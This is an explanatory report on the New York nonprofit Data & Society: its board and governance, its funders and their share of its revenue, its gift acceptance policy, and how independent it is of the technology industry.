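# Data & Society: its funders, its governance and its independence from the tech industry

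## What is Data & Society, and who controls it?

The Data & Society Research Institute, known as Data & Society, is a nonprofit in New York that studies how data, automation and AI affect people's lives. The technology scholar danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, where she worked as a researcher. It now has about 45 staff and researchers. It has recently studied data centres in Virginia and Pennsylvania, AI-driven fraud, and people who use chatbots as therapists. In the year to May 2025 the institute spent $6.7 million, about four-fifths of it on pay and benefits, according to its *Financial Statements* (2026).

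Much of what Data & Society's researchers publish criticises the technology industry. In 2025 they argued that data centres are not the future of American prosperity, that companies like Meta should answer for their part in AI scams, and that a bill presented as pro-innovation would shield tech firms from liability. The institute's *Annual Report* for that year gave its goal as shifting power "away from the tech industry, tech oligarchs, and the centralization of power". Because the institute criticises the industry and started on money from one of its largest companies, it needs to be able to show that donors cannot steer its criticism. That depends partly on who legally controls the institute.

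### A charity without owners

Data & Society is a Delaware corporation with no shares, so nobody can own it, buy it or take a profit from it. It is exempt from income tax as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It counts as a public charity because it gets enough of its support from the public, governments or other charities to avoid the stricter rules for private foundations. A board of directors is legally responsible for the organisation and oversees the executive director, who runs the staff.

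Donors get no vote in this arrangement, however large their gifts, but they do have softer kinds of influence. They can decline to give again or limit a gift to a particular purpose, and some know the people in charge.

As a public charity, Data & Society must also file a Form 990 every year, a tax return that shows its income, spending, officers and their pay. The public copy need not name donors, but the institute names many of them anyway. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) commits it to listing donations over $10,000 since its founding and to publishing its returns and audits, alongside a gift acceptance policy that governs whose money it takes. The accounts arrive late, though. The auditors signed those for the year to 31 May 2025 on 13 April 2026, more than ten months after the year ended.

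### The public-support test

To remain a public charity, an organisation has to pass an arithmetic test of how widely it raises its money. The tax authority, the IRS, classes Data & Society under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code, as the nonprofit directory page *Data & Society Research Institute* records. For that class, at least a third of all support over five years must come from the public. (An organisation that falls short can still qualify with as little as a tenth, if other facts show that it really does look to the public for money.)

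One donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the five-year total. Anything above that still goes into the total, so a very large gift makes the test harder to pass. Grants from governments, and from charities that meet the same test, count in full.

Data & Society's revenue for fiscal 2021 to 2025 totals $27,832,215, based on figures in ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute*. The most that any capped donor could count for is 2 per cent of that, or $556,644. The true cap may be a little lower, since the IRS excludes some kinds of revenue from its total. The MacArthur Foundation, a private foundation in Chicago, awarded the institute $1.4 million in 2024. At most about $557,000 of that can count as public support, while the other $843,000 only enlarges the total. To reach a third, the institute would need roughly $9.3 million of public support over the five years. If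 every donor were capped, that would take 17 donors, each giving at least the maximum.

So the test favours having many donors but does little to keep industry money out. A technology company's donation counts up to the cap, just as a family foundation's does. If the company gives through another public charity without earmarking the money for the institute, the whole sum may count.

The test also did not constrain Data & Society in the years just after Microsoft's founding gift. New charities get five years before they must pass it, and the institute claimed that grace period in its return for fiscal 2016, which Siviq's *Data & Society Research Institute Inc* reproduces. It was then filing under a related test, section 509(a)(2), which has different rules. Its public-charity status in those years is therefore not evidence that it had a broad base of donors.

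### What the board does

When it announced a change of president, Data & Society (2022) said its board was responsible for the institute's "organizational integrity and strategic direction", overseeing its finances and guiding its leadership.

Sitting directors choose new ones, as is common among US charities. In its fiscal 2016 return, the institute reported that it had no members or stockholders, that nobody outside the board could elect or appoint a director, and that the board's decisions needed no one else's approval. Microsoft therefore had no reserved seat, at least by then. Terms are renewable. The technology entrepreneur Anil Dash, the first treasurer, served for eight years, and boyd for about ten.

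The same return describes a conflict-of-interest policy. Directors and other covered people had to disclose their interests every year, the audit committee and outside lawyers reviewed the statements, and the board was responsible for compliance. The procedure is sound in principle, but the board then had only three voting members, boyd, Dash and the legal scholar John Palfrey, so any committee of directors reviewing the disclosures would have been reviewing its own members' or those of one other person. The institute also answered "no" on that return when asked whether a committee oversaw its audit, even though its policy gave an audit committee a role. The arrangement was better established by 2022, when the incoming president, Charlton McIlwain, had already served on an audit committee.

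The institute counted all three of those directors as independent, but Form 990 defines independence narrowly. The test is mostly whether a director takes pay from the charity or does business with it. Working for a company that gives money to the charity does not disqualify a director. So boyd could work for Microsoft, preside over an institute that Microsoft had helped start, and still count as independent.

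Directors serve without pay, according to the returns, and give very little time. Each of the three directors was listed at an average of one hour a week in fiscal 2016. The fiscal 2024 entries on Grantable, a site that compiles nonprofit data, appear to show the same figure for directors, against 40 hours for the executive director. An hour a week is enough to hire and fire an executive director, approve a budget and argue about strategy, but hardly enough to supervise individual reports. The paid leadership must therefore have day-to-day control over the research, and a donor who wanted to soften a particular finding would find a friend there more useful than one on the board.

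### From boyd to McIlwain

boyd was president of the board from 2013 to 2022 and worked for Microsoft Research, the company's research division, while she held the post. Her influence in the early years went well beyond a board seat. She signed the fiscal 2016 return as president, and she also led research at the institute. In its grant record *Data & Society Research Institute* (2015), the Sloan Foundation, a New York funder of science, named her as investigator on a $49,975 project about how computer scientists handle privacy and ethics. A second Sloan record (2019) has her as investigator on a $225,000 study of the US census. On the second grant, then, a serving Microsoft employee was both president of the charity that received the money and the leader of the project it paid for. Neither topic was Microsoft's business, and the returns show no pay to boyd from the institute.

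By then Janet Haven was running the institute day to day. The returns list her as director of programs for fiscal 2016 and 2017 and as executive director from fiscal 2018 onwards. Her pay in fiscal 2025 was $209,102. In a 2022 interview with the ACM, the main professional society for computer scientists, boyd said that she was no longer involved in day-to-day work and had decided "a few years ago" to go back to being a researcher. For about four years, then, Haven ran the institute while a Microsoft employee presided over the board that oversaw her.

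That ended in August 2022, when McIlwain, a vice provost at New York University who had joined the board in February 2021, took over as president, according to the tax return. The institute announced the change in October. boyd chose not to renew her term and left the board in March 2023, but has stayed on as an adviser without a director's vote. She has also moved to a chair in communication at Cornell University, according to the Computer History Museum's *danah boyd*. Data & Society's profile, also titled *danah boyd*, lists Cornell in the heading but still has Microsoft Research in the text.

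The board has meanwhile grown from three people to eight. The annual report on 2025, which Haven introduced as executive director in early 2026, lists the following directors:

| Director | Main post |
|---|---|
| Charlton McIlwain (president) | Vice provost, New York University |
| Catherine Bracy | Head of TechEquity Collaborative, a campaign group |
| Cindy Cohn | Head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group |
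| Raina Kumra | Partner at The Fund LA, an investor in start-ups, and founder of a food company |
| Michelle Miller | Director of innovation at a Harvard Law School labour centre |
| Ellen Pao | Head of Project Include, a diversity nonprofit |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Professor of computer science, Brown University |
| Felicia Wong | Senior fellow, Freedom Together Foundation |

Haven has no seat on the board, so she does not vote on her own oversight. No board member's main job is at a large technology company. By this measure, the institute is further from the industry than it was in its first nine years.

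### Personal ties to companies and funders

Personal ties matter most when they overlap with money. A director who draws a salary from a donor has something to lose if the institute offends that donor. Someone who left the donor years earlier may still have friends there and share its ways of thinking, but the donor no longer has leverage over them.

boyd's is the clearest overlap, since Microsoft was her employer when it made its founding gift. It does not follow that Microsoft used her to influence the research. The tie would have given the company an easy route if it had wanted one, and it gave boyd a private reason for caution that no disclosure form could remove. With a board of three, she also had a third of the votes.

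Two current directors, Pao and Kumra, have a different kind of interest in the industry. Data & Society introduced both as technology investors when they joined in January 2022. Pao had earlier been chief executive of Reddit and a venture capitalist at Kleiner Perkins, and Kumra was investing in young companies through The Fund. Both presumably gain when technology companies do well, which is relevant to the institute's writing on regulation. But the institute's latest annual report does not list Reddit, Kleiner Perkins or The Fund among its supporters, so there is no sign that either director represents a donor.

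Kumra once led strategy and investments for the technology ethics portfolio at Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The firm is on the institute's current list of supporters, but Kumra left it before she became a director. Alexander Macgillivray, board secretary until October 2021, was a former general counsel of Twitter. He went from the board to a technology post in the White House.

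Haven has a more direct link to funding, because she runs the organisation that applies for it. She previously worked at the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, according to InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, a hostile profile that accuses the institute of promoting censorship. That profile lists Open Society as a supporter of the institute in 2021, and the latest annual report also lists it. Haven was on the institute's payroll by fiscal 2017, so at least the recent support came well after her move. Open Society may be more receptive to a grant request from a former colleague. This is relevant to the institute's independence from the foundations that fund it, but has almost no bearing on its independence from the tech industry.

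Palfrey held his posts in the reverse order. The returns for fiscal 2015 to 2017 list him as secretary, and the one for fiscal 2018 lists him as "previous secretary". He became president of the MacArthur Foundation in 2019. MacArthur's $600,000 grant of 2018 came before he led the foundation. Its $1.4 million grant of 2024 came when its president was someone who had helped to govern Data & Society, a connection that a list of funders would not show. But about six years had passed since he was secretary, and MacArthur was already a substantial donor before he became its president.

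Advisers had a looser connection to the institute and no vote in its decisions. LittleSis' *Danah Boyd*, an entry in a database of connections among powerful people, lists as advisers two people from the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, the head of the start-up investor betaworks and an executive at Mastercard. The entry does not date these roles, but they suggest that the institute was once comfortable working with investors and executives.

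The newest director is Wong, who came from the Roosevelt Institute, an economic policy think tank, according to a September announcement (Data & Society, 2025). She works at the Freedom Together Foundation, a grant-maker that is not on Data & Society's list of supporters. If the foundation funded Data & Society while she held both positions, she would have a current tie to declare.

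## Who has paid for Data & Society, and how much does it depend on them?

Data & Society publishes a year-by-year list of its funders. The only company listed for 2013 is Microsoft, which appears as both Microsoft Corporation and Microsoft Research, the division where boyd worked. Twelve other funders joined Microsoft in 2014, including the Ford, Gates, Knight and MacArthur foundations, the Open Society Foundations and a federal agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF). Foundations have dominated the list since.

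### Microsoft's money

Microsoft is listed again in 2014, 2016 and 2017, and one of its 2013 grants ran until 2015, so it supported the institute in each of its first five calendar years. Data & Society wrote in its 2023 statement on independence that the funding relationship ended "with a final grant in 2017", and the list has no later Microsoft entry.

The size and terms of the founding gift are not public. The 2023 statement describes it only as "generous", and the funder list gives no amounts. But the institute's first tax return allows a rough upper limit. ProPublica shows contributions of $1,367,500 for fiscal 2014. Net assets at the end of that year exactly equal the year's surplus, so the institute had nothing left over from earlier years. Microsoft's recorded gifts up to 31 May 2014 therefore totaled at most $1.37 million, and less if any foundation grants had arrived by then.

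Some support could fall outside that ceiling. If Microsoft attached conditions to later instalments, the institute would have counted that money only after meeting them. Tax returns also leave donated staff time out of revenue, and boyd's unpaid work for the institute may have been time that Microsoft donated.

The institute could do without Microsoft's money by the end of the decade, whatever share of its funding that had been. In fiscal 2019, the first year that began after Microsoft's final grant, revenue was $6.86 million, down 4% from fiscal 2018 but well above the $4.78 million of fiscal 2017.

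### How foundations took over

MacArthur's early support was large for such a young organisation. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* (2015) put the foundation's first two grants at $1.2 million and noted that MacArthur had also helped to fund boyd's doctoral research. The MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* gives the exact figures: $875,000 for work on privacy and trust in young people's learning, and $400,000 for a study of "intelligent systems", software that makes decisions in place of people. Together, the two grants nearly equal the institute's revenue in fiscal 2014.

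MacArthur has made 14 grants totaling $4.76 million, about 7.6% of the $62.8 million that the institute took in between fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2025. The early grants paid for particular projects, but $3.3 million of the total came as general support in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2024. General support is worth more to a research institute than the same sum for a project, because the staff can decide what to study.

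Data & Society's largest single award with a public amount was $3 million from Knight, a foundation that funds journalism. Knight announced the award, for research on digital information, in *Knight invests $50 million to develop new field of research* (2019). If the institute recorded the full amount in fiscal 2020, Knight supplied 46% of its revenue that year.

The Ford Foundation has divided its money between general support and Labor Futures, the institute's programme on technology and work. Its grant *General support to advance public understanding of the social implications* covered 2021 to 2023, and the successor, *General support and core support for the Labor Futures Initiative*, ran until July 2025. The Mellon Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute, Inc* is a grant for a programme on "trustworthy infrastructures", about how people build trust online, and for a research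 repository.

The Hewlett Foundation has preferred to give general support. It gave $200,000 in June 2022 and $150,000 that August, and its *Data & Society* records another $600,000 in July 2023, spread over three years. The Internet Society Foundation gave $200,000 for research between December 2021 and May 2023.

The only available amounts for other funders come from websites that compile tax filings. Granted AI's *Data & Society Research Institute* lists $750,000 from the Packard Foundation in 2023 and, in 2024, $250,000 from Open Society and $66,000 from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which funds work on health. The site's $7 million total for the institute is too high because it includes every 2022 payment twice. Hewlett's own records show one grant of each amount. Without the duplicates, the total is about $5.6 million. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Data & Society Research Institute*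 lists an undated $1.5 million grant from the Someland Foundation.

These are the largest awards with known amounts:

| Awarded | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Knight Foundation | $3,000,000 | Research on digital information |
| Undated | Someland Foundation | $1,500,000 | Not stated |
| 2024 | MacArthur Foundation | $1,400,000 | General support, three years |
| 2023 | Mellon Foundation | $1,000,000 | Trustworthy infrastructures and a repository, two years |
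| 2020 | MacArthur Foundation | $900,000 | General support, three years |
| 2014 | MacArthur Foundation | $875,000 | Privacy and trust in young people's learning |
| 2023 | Ford Foundation | $775,000 | General support and labour research, two years |
| 2023 | Packard Foundation | $750,000 | "Just Societies" |
| 2021 | Ford Foundation | $650,000 | General support and labour research, two years |

The table omits Omidyar Network, Luminate and the Siegel Family Endowment, though all three have given repeatedly. A Siegel grant has been active in every year since 2017. The institute lists the early Omidyar money under Luminate, which split off from Omidyar Network only in 2018.

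### The federal grants

The NSF has funded the institute on and off since 2014. The first award, $299,840 according to the grant database Grantome, paid for a council on the ethics of big-data research. The latest is a planning grant, which the NSF lists as "Assessing Environmental Impacts of AI Through Participatory Methods". The grant is worth $300,000 over two years, and the institute shares the work with two researchers at the University of Virginia, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *NSF Funds Project to Examine Social, Environmental Impacts of AI*.

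There is no sign that the NSF cancelled that grant, though it looked vulnerable in 2025. The agency began cancelling awards that spring, including some on environmental justice and misinformation, as Physics Today reported in *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025). Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still names the NSF as a supporter. Tamara Kneese, who led the project, has since left Data & Society. When the UVA Environmental Institute announced her fellowship there in 2026, it did not mention the grant being terminated, and Kneese described her new work as building on pilot studies in Virginia and California.

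Cancelling the grant would have done the institute little financial harm. The full grant is $150,000 a year, about 2% of the institute's spending, and some of that may go to Virginia. The NSF reimburses costs, and the institute received $70,707 from all government grants in fiscal 2025.

Government support looks much bigger in an older set of accounts because it includes a pandemic loan that the federal government had agreed to forgive. In its audit for fiscal 2024, Data & Society reported $707,575 of government grants for the year before, and all but about $2,000 of that was the loan.

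### Why revenue swings

The institute's income has been much less steady than its spending, as these figures from ProPublica show:

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 2016 | 4.90 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| 2018 | 7.18 | 5.15 | 8.32 |
| 2020 | 6.46 | 5.68 | 10.27 |
| 2021 | 6.19 | 4.71 | 11.75 |
| 2022 | 3.29 | 5.25 | 9.79 |
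| 2023 | 5.89 | 5.48 | 10.19 |
| 2025 | 6.61 | 6.67 | 10.05 |

Revenue fell by almost half in fiscal 2022, although spending rose. Much of the drop probably reflects when grants were recorded. When a donor unconditionally promises money over several years, US accounting rules require the institute to record all of it as revenue in the year of the promise, less a small discount for later payments. Hewlett's $600,000, for example, would have counted as revenue in fiscal 2024 and added almost nothing in the next two years, although Hewlett was paying it in yearly instalments of $200,000.

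So income can seem to collapse in the year after funders promise several large grants. MacArthur's three-year grant of $900,000 dates from 2020, too early to count toward income for fiscal 2022, and Hewlett's award of June 2022 came nine days after that fiscal year ended. Over fiscal 2021 to 2023, the institute nearly broke even, taking in $15.37 million and spending $15.44 million.

Even so, fiscal 2022 was a weak year for new donations, and probably weaker than the table suggests. In November 2021 the government agreed to forgive $636,732 on another pandemic loan. The institute appears to have counted that as revenue in fiscal 2022, since it still owed the loan when the year began. If so, donors promised only about $2.65 million that year.

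The opposite happened in fiscal 2025, when revenue rose to $6.61 million but cash fell by $2.6 million, to $5.1 million, because donors had promised much of the new money but not yet paid it. Unpaid promises nearly doubled, to $4.9 million.

### Three donors and 64% of revenue

Data & Society has relied heavily on a few large donors since at least fiscal 2023. In fiscal 2025, three donors supplied about 64% of its revenue, or $4.2 million, according to the audit it published in 2026. The top three supplied 46%, about $2.7 million, the year before. In fiscal 2023, two donors gave 56% of contributions.

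The audits do not name these donors, but two of them can be inferred from the amounts if the institute booked its grants in full when it won them. Mellon awarded its $1 million in November 2023, which falls in fiscal 2024. The top three donors that year gave $2.7 million in total. If Mellon had not been among them, each would have given at least $1 million, for a total of at least $3 million, so Mellon must have been one of the three.

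MacArthur's $1.4 million from 2024 cannot belong to the same fiscal year as Mellon's $1 million and Hewlett's $600,000, because the three would again total $3 million. It therefore belongs to fiscal 2025, when the top three funders gave an average of $1.41 million each. MacArthur was almost certainly one of them, and the other two gave about $2.8 million together. Knight is plausibly one of those two, since the funder list includes a Knight grant running from 2024 to 2029, but the list doesn't give the grant's size.

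The 64% probably overstates how much of the institute's work these donors pay for. MacArthur's grant is 21% of revenue for fiscal 2025, but it has to last three years. Spread evenly, it comes to about $467,000 a year, or 7% of annual spending. The three donors together pay for about a fifth of the institute's costs if the other two gifts also cover three years, or about half if they cover only one.

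Donors' bargaining power also depends on how long their grants have left to run. A foundation that has unconditionally promised three years of funding has little influence over the institute at first, but much more when the money is running out and the institute needs a renewal. The funder list gives 2026 as the final year for eight grants, from MacArthur, Hewlett, Packard, Omidyar Network, Siegel, the Internet Society Foundation, the NSF and the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund. Only Knight's runs later. The institute was therefore more exposed to its donors' opinions in 2026 than in fiscal 2025, when the concentration figure was highest but donors had only recently promised the money.

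None of this shows that a donor has used its position to influence the institute. Concentration measures how much funding the institute would lose if a donor left, and that donor may have no interest in how the research turns out. The donors may also want different things, and three foundations with different priorities have less power over the institute than one donor giving as much as all three combined.

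### Restricted gifts and reserves

Restricted contributions, which donors limit to a purpose, a period or both, made up about 86% of contributions in fiscal 2025, up from 73% in fiscal 2024 and 62% in fiscal 2023. These figures overstate donors' control over the institute's research, because accounting rules treat a promise payable next year as restricted until the payment falls due, even if the donor sets no limit on how the institute spends the money.

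On 31 May 2025, Data & Society still held $6.4 million in restricted money. Of this, $2.5 million was for later years' operations, and $1.9 million was for "research capacity", which leaves the staff plenty of discretion. About $2 million, or 31%, was for narrower purposes: work on labour, health, climate and trustworthy infrastructures, a fellowship, and a network that connects academics with government officials.

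Donors can use that last $2 million to influence what the institute studies without changing its findings. A foundation interested in labour can pay for more research on it, as Ford has done. The balance for labour fell from $617,000 to $233,000 during fiscal 2025, as Ford's two-year grant approached its end, while the balance for climate rose from zero to $197,000. If no one renews the money for a topic, the institute must pay for the research from general funds or do less of it. The accounts don't show whether the researchers or the funders first proposed these topics.

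The institute can refuse a donor more easily when it has more unrestricted money. It had $3.64 million at the end of fiscal 2025, enough for about six and a half months of spending. Two years earlier it had $7.51 million, enough for more than sixteen months. Total net assets stayed near $10 million over the same period, so they don't show this decline. Some of the restricted money will become available as payments fall due. Including the $2.5 million meant for later operations, the institute had enough for about eleven months of spending.

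The free reserves could still cover the loss of any one typical funder. If MacArthur withdrew, they could replace its $467,000 a year for almost eight years, as long as nothing else went wrong. If the three largest donors all left, the reserves would last about two and a half years if those donors had been giving a combined $1.4 million a year, but only ten months if they had been giving $4.2 million. The institute would have to start cutting jobs well before the reserves ran out, since staff account for most of its costs.

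### What the published records leave out

The funder list's $10,000 threshold is low, at about 0.15% of the institute's annual revenue. The lack of amounts is a bigger gap, because readers can't tell a $15,000 donor from a $1.4 million one.

Outsiders can look up many of the foundation grants because US private foundations must list them in their tax returns, but companies have no such duty. Readers can therefore find out what MacArthur gave in 2014 but not what Microsoft gave in 2013, although the Microsoft figure matters more for judging the institute's independence from the tech industry. The foundations' databases also have gaps. A Ford Foundation record, for example, lists $0 for a grant running from June 2025 to May 2026, which is presumably not the real amount.

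The largest donor of fiscal 2023 is harder to identify than those of the next two years. Two donors gave about $2.9 million between them, so at least one gave $1.4 million or more. The Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur databases show no award of that size in that fiscal year. The funder list includes an "Anonymous" entry for 2022, as it does for each year from 2016 to 2019. That entry could refer to the large gift, but no evidence connects the two. The institute says it knows who its anonymous donors are and withholds their names only from the public.

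Recent information is also limited. The yearly list stops at 2024. The 2025 annual report names 23 supporters, all already on the list, so there is no sign of a new funder that year. It omits the Internet Society Foundation, even though the list dates that foundation's current grant to 2026. If the auditors keep to their recent schedule, the accounts for fiscal 2026 will appear in about April 2027, and the accounts covering most of the 2026 renewals will appear a year later.

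## What money will Data & Society refuse, and what links to industry remain?

Data & Society's gift acceptance policy has been in force since January 2020. The full policy does not appear to be public, but the institute summarised it in its 2023 statement on independence. According to that statement, the questions it asks about each potential donor include which other groups the donor supports, what the donor's ethics and values are, whether the donor shows a "visible commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion", and what conditions the donor wants to attach to the gift.

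The institute says it turns down donors whose reputation or actions "clearly run counter to our values", and those who might cast doubt on its independence "through perceived influence over our work". The second rule could be very broad, because it requires no evidence that a donor has tried to influence its work. On a strict reading, the institute could refuse almost any large technology company.

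The summary contains no outright ban on money given directly by companies, no list of excluded industries and no limit on the share of the budget that one donor may supply. Data & Society could take a company's money if it approved of the company's conduct, accepted the conditions attached and expected nobody to suspect influence.

The last operating company on the institute's funder list appears in 2018, more than a year before the policy began, so the policy was not what ended its reliance on company gifts.

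The institute's other promises also rely on its own judgement. Data & Society's *Our Supporters* page rules out funding that would affect its ability to work "free of external interference". It also promises to protect the independence of researchers and fellows in their "individual funding relationships", which suggests that some of them have their own funding. A list of the institute's donors would not necessarily show who pays a fellow directly.

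### Who applies the policy?

The published summary does not identify who makes the decisions. It refers questions about the policy to the associate director of development, a fundraiser. Fundraisers may not make the final decisions, but it would matter if they did, because their job is to bring money in.

The summary gives no example of a refused gift either, so outsiders cannot check how the institute applies its policy. They see only the donors it accepted, and that list would be the same under a strict policy or a lax one if nobody objectionable had offered money.

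Data & Society's policy requires it to know who its anonymous donors are so that it can vet them, but readers can't vet them themselves. All but one of the "Anonymous" entries on its funder list date from before the policy.

Donor-advised funds make the rule harder to apply. A donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The sponsor is legally the giver, and many sponsors let account holders hide their names from the recipient. Data & Society's *Donor-Advised Fund Donations* (2026) invites such gifts without explaining how the institute will learn who the donors are. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds, is on the funder list for 2024, but its entry does not show whether the money came from a donor's account or the foundation's own budget.

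### Gifts from companies

Apart from Microsoft, few companies have given to the institute directly. Data & Society's list of funders includes Samsung Accelerator, the electronics company's programme for start-ups, and IST Research, a data and technology contractor, in 2014. It lists Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, jointly with NY Media Lab in 2015, and Sage Publishing, an academic publisher, in 2018. Each entry appears only once, and none states what the money was for.

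These gifts are weak evidence of industry influence today. The latest is eight years old, and Sage sells journals and books, not the kind of technology the institute usually criticises. The Samsung and Bloomberg entries are closer to the institute's subject, but without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether the money was trivial or paid for a substantial project.

Data & Society can still receive small amounts of corporate money through gift matching. On its donation page, it encourages supporters to ask their employers to match their gifts, and it excludes no employer. If a Google engineer gave $500 and Google matched it, the institute would receive $500 from Google. Such sums would normally be too small to appear on the funder list, and they would give the company very little leverage because the employee picks the charity.

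### Money that passes through other organisations

Intermediary money comes from a nonprofit, university centre or pooled fund that companies or technology investors wholly or partly finance. Of the intermediaries on the list, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund had the largest pool of money, having raised $26 million by 2017. Etulain, Barry and Horváth evaluated the fund for the Miami Foundation, which managed the money. They reported gifts of $10 million each from Luminate and Reid Hoffman, $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett.

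None of those four donors was a company, but about four-fifths of the money came from technology fortunes. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also had a current interest in the industry. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, the year of Microsoft's last grant to the institute.

Data & Society was one of five research organisations and think tanks that together received about $1.2 million, or 5% of the roughly $23 million the fund awarded. An equal split would have given it around $230,000. The fund found many of its grantees through the contacts of its director and of its two host institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. A committee with six voting members advised on which grantees to choose.

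The evaluators presented the fund as a possible counterweight to the industry's resources. But Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked at the Media Lab, argued that the lab's AI ethics research served companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

Etulain and colleagues described the programme as active from 2017 to 2022, but the institute lists the fund under 2024 and among its supporters for 2025. The programme awarded about $2.7 million less than it had raised, so the institute's latest grant from the fund may have come from the remaining money.

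Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with campaigners and academics, gave the institute money in 2018 and had more direct corporate backing. Its *Transparency and Governance* lists the original funders as Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its AI lab DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Some of Microsoft's money may therefore have reached Data & Society in the year after the company's own grants ended. The companies' share of the 2018 payment cannot be calculated, because foundations also support the partnership and the payment's amount and purpose are not public.

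The Partnership on AI has some protection against influence from its corporate donors. It treats their main gifts as general support, so a company cannot tie one to a particular project, and its directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. But its bylaws reserve half the board seats for companies. An older Partnership on AI web page lists Data & Society as a member, so the relationship went beyond a single payment. Another member, the digital rights group Access Now, resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership changed companies' attitudes.

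The Mozilla Foundation, a funder since 2023, has a less obvious link to industry. It owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and that company has long depended on payments from Google for search traffic.

### The IBM-linked grant

The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab is the best test of the gift acceptance policy, because a technology company both funds the lab and helps run it. IBM committed $20 million over ten years, according to the lab's *2024 CFP Projects* (2025). In January 2025, IBM staff held three of the seven posts in the lab's administration and three of the six seats on its steering committee. The company's motive, as stated openly in the lab's programme, was that industry had to "prove to the world that we can be responsible".

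The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab gave Data & Society a grant in 2024 to study "literacy interventions" for generative AI, meaning ways to help people understand and use tools such as chatbots. The lab's award announcement lists two Data & Society researchers, Ranjit Singh and Emnet Tafesse, and a partner at the University of Notre Dame, Karla Badillo-Urquiola.

The exact amount of the award is not public, but the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Call for Proposals* capped awards at $60,000. The 17 winning projects received an average of about $55,000. The maximum award would have been about 1% of Data & Society's reported fiscal 2024 revenue of $5.86 million.

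The institute's researchers had a lot of freedom in choosing their topic. The lab set a broad theme, the ethics of large AI models, and invited applicants to propose their own projects, including on subjects the call did not mention. It then chose which proposals to fund and paired each winning team with a Notre Dame faculty member.

It is unclear whether IBM had a say in that decision, because the lab has not named the people who selected the 2024 projects. The steering committee may have had no part in the selection. IBM staff were senior enough in the lab to influence the theme, though perhaps not the individual awards.

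The terms for the following year suggest that IBM would have struggled to suppress an unwelcome result. Under the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2024-2025 Call for Proposals*, grantees owned their work and had to publish it under an open licence and send the lab quarterly reports. The selection criteria included novelty, method and engagement with ethics, and people affiliated with IBM could not apply. Data & Society's grant came a year earlier, so its terms may have differed.

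A company can still benefit from research it does not control. Teaching people to use chatbots wisely makes them partly responsible for avoiding harm. A company that sells AI is more comfortable with that than with research on whether to restrict its products. Applicants also know who is paying and may propose work the funder will like. There is no sign that Singh and Tafesse did so, and AI literacy is a reasonable subject for the institute.

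The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Projects* describes eleven studies that paired Notre Dame faculty with IBM researchers, but Data & Society's project was not one of them. The same page lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of Data & Society's main donors, as the IBM-funded lab's partners in paying for a training programme for journalists.

Data & Society took the grant four years after its policy began. It has not published its reasons, but presumably it decided that the university was enough of a buffer or that the sum was too small to worry about. Both views are defensible as judgments about actual influence, but they fit less well with a policy that treats perceived influence as grounds for refusal, since IBM employees held half the seats on the lab's steering committee.

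### Foundations with technology fortunes

Much more of the institute's money comes from tech-wealth foundations, whose founders made their fortunes in technology. The years below are those in which the funder list shows a new grant:

| Funder | Source of the fortune | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Luminate | eBay (Pierre Omidyar) | 2014, 2016, 2019, 2022 |
| Omidyar Network | eBay (Pierre Omidyar) | 2022, 2024 |
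| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | Craigslist (Craig Newmark) | 2017, 2021, 2024 |
| Siegel Family Endowment | Two Sigma, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm (David Siegel) | 2017, 2018, 2019, 2022, 2024 |
| Pivotal Ventures | Microsoft (Melinda French Gates) | 2018, 2019 |
| Gates Foundation | Microsoft (Bill Gates) | 2014 |
| Hewlett Foundation | Hewlett-Packard (William Hewlett) | 2018, 2022, 2023 |
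| Packard Foundation | Hewlett-Packard (David Packard) | 2023 |

The Hewlett and Packard foundations are the easiest funders to defend. David Packard died in 1996 and William Hewlett in 2001, so neither foundation has a living founder with a business to protect. Their endowments may well include technology shares, as most large portfolios do, but that gives them no special reason to shield one company from criticism.

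The other donors in the table are alive, so they can still own technology shares, invest in start-ups and have friends who run the companies that the institute studies. The funder list doesn't show their holdings, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them would lose money if regulators took the institute's advice. Siegel's fortune comes from trading across financial markets, so it depends less on any single technology company than a founder's shares would.

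Apart from Microsoft, none of the companies in the table is a leading AI developer or a large social media platform. A report on Meta's scam adverts or on data centres would not obviously threaten eBay or Craigslist. Money from the Microsoft fortune is harder to judge, because French Gates's Pivotal Ventures began funding the institute just after Microsoft stopped. But French Gates was giving her own money, and she did not run Microsoft.

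Foundations can also pay for changes inside the institute. In October 2021, the Hewlett Foundation gave $60,000 for the institute's diversity, equity and inclusion efforts, as much as the IBM-linked lab would pay for a research project. The grant fit the institute's stated values, so it is hard to call it interference, but it shows that foundations, like companies, can have their own aims when they give money.

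### What would a strict ban change?

The AI Now Institute, which also studies the social effects of AI, has a clearer rule. As of November 2026, it takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it examines. Foundations pay for its work, and it says their grants are generally not earmarked for particular projects.

An outsider could show that AI Now had broken that ban by finding one company among its donors. Data & Society's policy depends on its judgement of each donor, so no single name on its list could prove a breach. A ban also helps an organisation resist making exceptions when money is short.

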